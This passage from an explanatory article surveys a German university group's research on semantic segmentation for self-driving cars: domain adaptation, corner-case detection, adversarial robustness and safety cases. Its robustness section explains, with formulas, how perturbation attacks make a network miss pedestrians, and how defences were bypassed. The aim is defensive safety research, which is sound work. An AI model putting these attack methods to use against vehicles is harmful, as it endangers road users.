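Methods that still have the labelled training images do better. The best one in the comparison reached 43.6 percent when adapting from GTA-5 and 41.1 percent from SYNTHIA. UBNA also works only in networks with batch normalisation, and UBNA+ needs settings tuned to the new images, which the team chose using labelled examples. Adapting to KITTI lowered the network's score on Cityscapes by about three points. Adapting back to Cityscapes restored most of that loss, but the system has to detect when the surroundings have changed.

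Löhdefink had worked on that last problem in 2020. He fed the camera images into a second network that compresses and rebuilds them, and scored how well it rebuilt them. Images unlike the training set give a different distribution of scores from the training images. He measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match the other. In his experiments, this distance correlated with the loss in segmentation quality. Because it compares sets of images, it is better suited to detecting nightfall or a new country than to judging a single frame.

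The group tried other ways of adapting without the original images. For KI Delta Learning, Termöhlen kept only the old labels, which take far less space than photographs, and a network that generates almost photorealistic images from them. In 2021 he and his colleagues instead changed the style of incoming images.

A related problem arises when a network has to learn a new class, because training it on that class alone tends to erase what it learned about the old ones. In 2020, Klingner, Bär, Donn and Fingscheidt presented a method that needs only new images with labels for the new classes, without the old images or their labels. TU Braunschweig calls this class-incremental learning.

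### Finding corner cases

Adaptation helps when all the images change in a similar way, but it does little for a single unusual event, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bolte, Bär and colleagues noted that such events had no accepted definition, and proposed defining a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location behaving in a way the system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly appears in the sky is unpredictable but usually irrelevant to driving, as is an erratic pedestrian far from the car's path.

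Their detector, which they developed with Volkswagen's support, has a part for each element of this definition. One network predicts the current video frame from the previous ones, and the detector subtracts the real frame from the prediction. A second network segments the real frame. The detector then keeps the prediction errors only for people, riders and six kinds of vehicle, and sets all others to zero. Finally, it gives more weight to errors near the bottom of the image, where objects are usually closer:

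$$\epsilon'_t=\sum_i e_{t,\mathrm{rel}}^2(i)\left(1-\frac{h_i}{H-1}\right)$$

Here e is the remaining error at pixel i, h is the pixel's row counted from the bottom, and H is the number of rows. An error of 10 on a pedestrian adds 100 to the sum if the pixel is in the bottom row and 50 if it is halfway up the image. The same error on a building adds nothing. The detector then rescales the sums so that the lowest in a given set of frames becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

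Fine textures caused large errors even in ordinary scenes, so Bolte and colleagues blurred both frames before subtracting them. They trained the predictor on two short videos at a time and tested it on a third. In the video they describe, a pedestrian crossing the road at a bend received the highest score. A car turning off ahead and an oncoming car also stood out.

These were only examples. No labelled collection of corner cases existed, so the team could not measure how many events the detector missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Height in the image is also only a rough guide to distance. The scores are relative, so if the detector rescales each recording separately, even an uneventful one has a frame with a score of 1. This does little harm when engineers search hours of video for useful training material, but a warning system in a car needs a fixed reference.

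The group began to collect its own data. It bought cameras and a computer for a car, and volunteers from the institute acted out dangerous situations. Meanwhile, Breitenstein and Termöhlen sorted corner cases into levels in a 2020 paper, with the expected difficulty of detection increasing from the top level to the bottom.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image signal itself | Overexposure |
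| Domain | The general appearance of the images | A different country |
| Object | An object the network does not know | Unknown debris on the road |
| Scene | The place or number of known objects | A crowd at a demonstration |
| Scenario | The course of events over several frames | A pedestrian suddenly crossing |

The 2019 detector mainly addresses the last level. It can miss an unknown object because the segmentation network assigns the object to one of the classes it was trained on. If that class is "road" or "building", the detector discards the error.

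Breitenstein therefore built three prototypes for the object and scene levels, TU Braunschweig reported. The first looks for areas where the network spreads its probabilities over many classes, a sign that it may not recognise the object. The second compares each object's position with where objects of its class normally appear. The third counts the objects in an image and compares the total with reference data, so it can detect a crowd even if the network recognises every person in it.

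Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, added more examples and matched each level with suitable detection methods. The joint project with Volkswagen had ended by then, but the work continued in KI Data Tooling. In 2021 Fingscheidt also wrote about how to describe corner cases with researchers from other institutions, including Daniel Bogdoll, Marius Zöllner and Bernhard Sick. A 2023 paper addressed which corner cases matter for segmentation. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), by other researchers, cites six publications from the series.

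### Segmentation since 2023

UBNA adapts a network once images from the new surroundings are available, while domain generalisation tries to make a network robust before it encounters those surroundings. Termöhlen, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2023), in *A Re-Parameterized Vision Transformer (ReVT) for Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, trained several copies of a network with artificially altered images, then averaged their weights into a single network. This network takes no longer to run than one copy, whereas an ensemble, the usual way to combine networks, has to run all of them on every image. On standard benchmarks, the averaged network raised the best mIoU from 46.3 to 47.3 percent for small networks and from 47.8 to 50.1 percent for medium-sized ones.

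ReVT is a transformer, a type of network that uses a calculation called attention to relate distant parts of an image. Transformers mostly use a form of normalisation that stores no averages, so UBNA would have little to update in them.

Breitenstein turned to amodal segmentation, which also infers the hidden parts of objects, such as the legs of a pedestrian behind a parked car. Training a network to do this on video normally requires labeling the hidden parts frame by frame. In *Foundation Models for Amodal Video Instance Segmentation in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Jünger and colleagues (2024) avoided this by starting from the Segment Anything Model, a foundation model, meaning a large network that can be adapted to many tasks because it was trained on very broad data. They fine-tuned it on single images to outline whole objects. For a video, another method first finds and tracks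 the visible parts, and the adapted model then uses points from these parts to identify which object to complete. The method achieved the best results of its time without any amodal labels for video.

Another line of work returned to compression. Several high-resolution cameras can overload a car's computer, so the car may process the images only partly and send the intermediate result to a data centre. The data centre normally rebuilds the full intermediate result before segmenting the images. *Distributed Semantic Segmentation with Efficient Joint Source and Task Decoding* (2024) combines these two steps in one network.

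Nazir, Inti and colleagues extended the idea to SegDeformer, an accurate but slow transformer, in *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Transformer for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (2025), a joint work with Volkswagen. They train the system to minimise a weighted sum of the segmentation error and the number of bits sent. The system can therefore drop information that the segmentation does not need, much as a speech codec drops detail that listeners do not notice.

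The decoder works directly on the compressed data, which has half the height and half the width of the original intermediate result, and so a quarter as many positions. The computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the number of positions, so it falls to about a sixteenth. When images are sent to a data centre, the new decoder needs only 0.04 percent of the parameters that the previous best system needed there, measured on Cityscapes. Serving many cars at once would therefore take far fewer computing resources.

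The same shortcut helps when the whole network runs in the car. On Cityscapes, it raised the speed from 1.4 to 16.5 images a second, roughly the rate at which the Cityscapes cameras recorded, with about the same mIoU.

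## Robustness research and views on the safety of perception

Most mIoU figures in the group's vision papers come from unaltered images. An adversarial perturbation, a deliberately computed change to an image, can ruin the output of a network that does well on the clean image, even though a person may not see the change.

### Good scores and missing pedestrians

In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a magazine article written with Volkswagen, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues demonstrated the problem by attacking ICNet. This segmentation network processes 19 to 26 full-size images a second, depending on the graphics card, and reaches an mIoU of 67.26 percent on the Cityscapes validation images. The researchers chose it partly because it analyses each image at several sizes, and earlier research had found that such networks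 are often more robust.

The simplest attack they explain is the fast gradient sign method. Training changes the network's weights to reduce its error J, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image x to increase the error:

$$\mathbf x^{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbf x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\mathbf x}J\right)$$

The gradient ∇J shows, for each colour value of each pixel, whether raising that value increases or reduces the error. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every value by λ in the direction that increases the error. With λ = 1, each value changes by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, which is practically invisible. But a picture of 1024 × 2048 pixels has about 6.3 million colour values, and all these small changes tend to increase the error. Random noise of the same size changes some values in the direction that reduces the error,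 so much of its effect cancels out.

Other attacks repeat the step many times and limit the total change. Bär and colleagues used one of these to erase a whole class from the output. The attacker takes the network's segmentation, gives every pedestrian pixel the class of the nearest pixel that is not a pedestrian, and alters the image until the network produces this false result. In their example, the pedestrians vanished although no colour value changed by more than 10. The same method removed cars. The rest of the scene stayed intact, so the false output looked plausible.

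This attack lowered the mIoU over the whole validation set only from 67.3 to 57.6 percent. Because mIoU is an average over the 19 classes that Cityscapes scores, a network that missed every pedestrian and made no other mistake would lose just 5.3 points.

An attacker has little time to compute a new perturbation for each image when a camera takes 20 pictures a second. Bär and colleagues therefore also tried a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on almost any image. They used Fast Feature Fool, which needs no sample images because it looks for a pattern that strongly activates every layer of the network. This pattern cut the mIoU to 4.6 percent.

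The attacker still has to get the pattern into the car's data. Bär and colleagues suggest that one way to do this could be through the links vehicles use to share sensor data. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues are more worried about adversarial patches in the street, since an attacker can put these up without hacking any vehicle. The attacks on ICNet did not include such patches.

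Bär and colleagues tried two defences that clean the image before it reaches the network. Image quilting replaces each small patch of the image with the most similar one from a store of a million clean patches. Non-local means, a denoising method, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels that have similar surroundings. The table gives the mIoU in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Non-local means | Image quilting | Both |
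|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a class | 57.6 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| Universal pattern | 4.6 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 46.0 |

Together the defences recovered more than half of the loss in both cases. However, the attacker targeted the unprotected network and did not take the defences into account. Quilting is meant to stop attackers from calculating a useful gradient, but Bär and colleagues concede that other researchers had already bypassed such defences by approximating the gradient.

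This is why they call for certification, meaning methods that prove a network's robustness. Such a proof would cover every change up to a given size, not only the attacks that were tested. They say it is "to some extent true" that today's networks are unsuitable for safety-critical driving functions if the only protection is to clean the input. They advise car companies to concentrate on certification, and also want redundancy, fusion of several sources and fallback strategies. Certification would not help, however, when a network misses a pedestrian in an unaltered image.

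### Redundant networks

The group had already tried redundancy two years earlier. In *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation*, Bär, Hüger and colleagues (2019) combined three segmentation networks: a fixed teacher, a fixed student and a second student that keeps adapting. A student network normally learns to imitate its teacher's output, and sometimes also the values in its inner layers. But if two networks have similar inner values, an image that fools one will probably fool the other. The team therefore added an "inverse feature matching" loss, which rewards the adapting student for having different inner values while it learns to segment the scene.

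They tested the system on Cityscapes with adversarial images computed from the fixed student, and measured the mIoU ratio:

$$Q=\frac{\mathrm{mIoU}_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\mathrm{mIoU}_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

The ratio of the score under attack to the score on clean images rose from about 35 to about 80 percent. A network that scores 60 percent on clean images would score about 48 percent under attack instead of 21. Bär, Hüger and colleagues describe the remaining segmentation quality as "reasonably high", which suggests that the method somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

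In the follow-up, *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks with a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution* (2020), the group changed the loss to treat the layers differently, which improved the adapting student by more than 20 points of mIoU. The group also added a majority vote to detect and correct errors. If three networks are each wrong on 10 percent of the pixels and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together on only 2.8 percent. If all three fail on the same pixels, the figure stays at 10 percent and the vote does not help.

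The 2019 result assumes an attacker who knows the fixed networks but not the current state of the adapting one. An attacker who knew all three networks could look for a single perturbation that fools them together. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) make this objection in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* and add that the Braunschweig researchers had noted the problem themselves. Halmosi et al. consider such methods useful in practice, but not "hard defenses".

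Constant adaptation may also protect less than it seems. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that adjust the input or the network during use, giving the attacker full knowledge of each. One defence had a reported accuracy of 51 percent under attack, but its accuracy in their test was 3.7 percent. Four of the nine weakened a network that was already robust, and the slowest took 518 times as long as the network without it. The study covered image classifiers and did not include the Braunschweig system, but the ratio of 80 percent would still need a test of this kind before a car maker could rely on it.

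### Training segmentation with depth

The group's other remedy is multi-task training, which does not rely on keeping anything secret from the attacker. In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) trained one network to segment images and estimate depth at the same time, using 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images for segmentation and 28,937 unlabelled KITTI video frames for depth.

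Both tasks share an encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, and each has its own decoder. In training, each task produces a gradient g that shows how the encoder should change, and the team mixed the two:

$$\mathbf g^{\mathrm{total}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf g^{\mathrm{depth}}+\lambda\,\mathbf g^{\mathrm{seg}}$$

In the main experiments λ was 0.1, so depth had nine times the weight of segmentation in the encoder. After training, the team discarded the depth decoder. The finished network takes a single image, outputs a segmentation and needs no more computation than a network trained only for segmentation.

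Klingner and colleagues tested it with two kinds of random noise, the one-step gradient attack and a stronger, repeated version called PGD. They gave noise and attacks the same average strength, measured in steps of the 0-to-255 scale, to make the results comparable. At strength 8, the network kept 61.4 percent of its clean mIoU under Gaussian noise but only 31.9 percent under the one-step attack. The table shows the share of clean mIoU each network kept under the one-step attack on Cityscapes.

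| Attack strength | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 63.8% | 43.9% | 29.6% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Segmentation and depth | 73.6% | 59.9% | 52.2% | 31.9% | 14.5% |

Unlike many defences, this one also improved results on clean images, raising the mIoU from 63.5 to 67.4 percent on Cityscapes and from 43.0 to 49.6 percent on KITTI. But at attack strength 8, the better network still reached an mIoU of only about 21.5 percent, far too low for driving. Even at a strength of a quarter of one step, its mIoU fell by more than a quarter.

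The weighting also matters, since with λ = 0.9 the mIoU on KITTI fell to 29.8 percent, well below that of the network trained for segmentation alone. Klingner and colleagues suspect that at least some of the gains come from the greater variety of images rather than from the depth task. Later experiments by the group support this. When the video for depth training also came from Cityscapes, the best network kept 21.8 percent of its score at strength 8, compared with 33.4 percent when the video came from KITTI.

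The attacks used the gradients of the network under test, so the attacker knew this defence. They were not the strongest possible attacks, because both are designed to increase the average error over all pixels and can keep increasing the error on pixels that are already misclassified. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) introduced attacks designed for segmentation, which beat earlier ones by more than 10.3 percent in mIoU.

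Halmosi and colleagues went further by running ten attacks on every image and counting only the most successful one. They applied this test to 22 networks trained with adversarial images. The networks had no robustness when only half of their training images were adversarial. One of these had an mIoU of 63.9 percent on clean Cityscapes images and 0.01 percent under attack. A network trained only on adversarial images scored 20.3 percent under attack but only 31.2 percent on clean images, less than half the score of an ordinary network. Small objects were often easier to attack than large ones, which is a concern for detecting distant pedestrians.

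The Braunschweig network was not part of that test. Halmosi and colleagues call multi-task training a very promising direction, but point out that nobody knows how many tasks are needed or how well the method carries over to other data. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, 2020) independently found that training on several tasks makes networks more robust to attacks on a single one. The network's advantage over ordinary training is therefore credible, but its scores would probably be much lower under the newer attacks.

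### KI Absicherung and the 2022 book

KI Absicherung, a project funded by the German economics ministry, dealt with attacks among other problems. Its 24 partners from industry and research worked on a safety argument for machine-learned perception. The project's leaders, Stephan Scholz, Michael Mock and Fabian Hüger, write in a note at the front of a 2022 book that established safety processes "cannot simply be transferred to machine learning methods".

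That book is *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022). Fingscheidt writes in the preface that when he saw the first draft of a literature survey Sebastian Houben was preparing with many project partners, he immediately thought it should be more than "some project deliverable" and become the core of a book. Houben and Hanno Gottschalk, whom Fingscheidt credits with expertise in uncertainty and safety, became his co-editors. Fingscheidt also writes there that the book would not exist without the project, although some chapters come from outside it.

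The survey has 41 authors, including Fingscheidt and several of his doctoral researchers, and covers practical methods for finding and fixing weaknesses in neural networks. The 14 chapters that follow deal with training data, robustness, uncertainty and safety. Fingscheidt co-wrote two of them. One continues the work on depth and segmentation, and the other is about creating universal perturbations that also fool networks they were not made for. The editors recommend including such attacks in every test of environment perception.

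Gottschalk, Matthias Rottmann and Maida Saltagic ask in their chapter whether redundant sensors could reduce the enormous amount of test data needed to show that a car drives better than a human. As with the majority vote, the difficulty is that errors may be correlated. Two systems that each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters will both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters if their errors are independent, but once in 10,000 if they share a tenth of their failures.

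In another chapter, Svetlana Pavlitskaya and two colleagues combine a network trained on motorways with one trained on city streets. In their tests, the combined result differed from both networks' results on at most about one percent of the pixels. In ambiguous traffic scenes, these pixels were usually in overexposed, blurred or barely visible areas. Such disagreement could serve as a warning, except when both networks make the same mistake.

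Fingscheidt states his position most clearly in the book's introduction, which he signed with Gottschalk and Houben. They write that deep neural networks have taken over in environment perception, often replacing classical methods from signal processing, tracking and control theory. This raises many questions, and they call one of them, how safe an AI system actually is, "of fundamental interest". They present methods that may help answer it, but do not claim that any of them settles it.

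His own preface mainly explains the book's focus on robustness, uncertainty, data and safety. In the foreword, Mohan Trivedi of the University of California, San Diego, warns more sharply that excitement about automated driving tempts people to ignore unsolved technical problems. Neither the preface nor the introduction discusses alignment, governance or AI risk in general.

### From component scores to vehicle safety

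Better scores for a perception network do not mean that the car is safe. Willers and colleagues, who work at Bosch, list this among nine safety concerns about deep learning. In their example, a car driving at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The error hardly matters because the car would take a minute to get there, but common metrics count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. The score therefore makes the network look less safe than it is. Scores can also make a network look safer than it is, as in the attack that erased pedestrians, where the average stayed fairly high while the most important objects disappeared.

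*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), also from Bosch, describes how a weakness in a network can become a danger on the road. Something must trigger the weakness, the network must then produce a wrong output, and that output must make the car behave dangerously. If a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires stopping for another sign that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops. Risk depends on how often an event happens and how severe its consequences are, whereas ordinary training gives every example the same weight. Abrecht and colleagues suggest giving dangerous cases more weight or including them more often in the training data.

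In the book's chapter on safety assurance, Simon Burton and his four coauthors largely accept the objection. They explain that current automotive standards require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Measurements of a network's performance are part of that evidence. Developers also need to define what performance is acceptable, look for weaknesses specific to machine learning, and reduce their effects during development and on the road.

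Burton and his coauthors also describe a "semantic gap" between what society expects of a car and what engineers can write down as technical requirements. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is one reason to use machine learning. A network may therefore pass all its developers' tests and still fail in a situation they did not think of. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a technical fault, requires manufacturers to show that the risk from unknown situations is acceptable and to keep monitoring cars in use.

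In such a safety case, the group's experiments can support the claim that a particular network has become less sensitive to particular disturbances. They can't show how often these disturbances occur on the road, whether radar or LiDAR would reveal the error, or whether the car would brake in time, because the tests evaluate only the segmented image.
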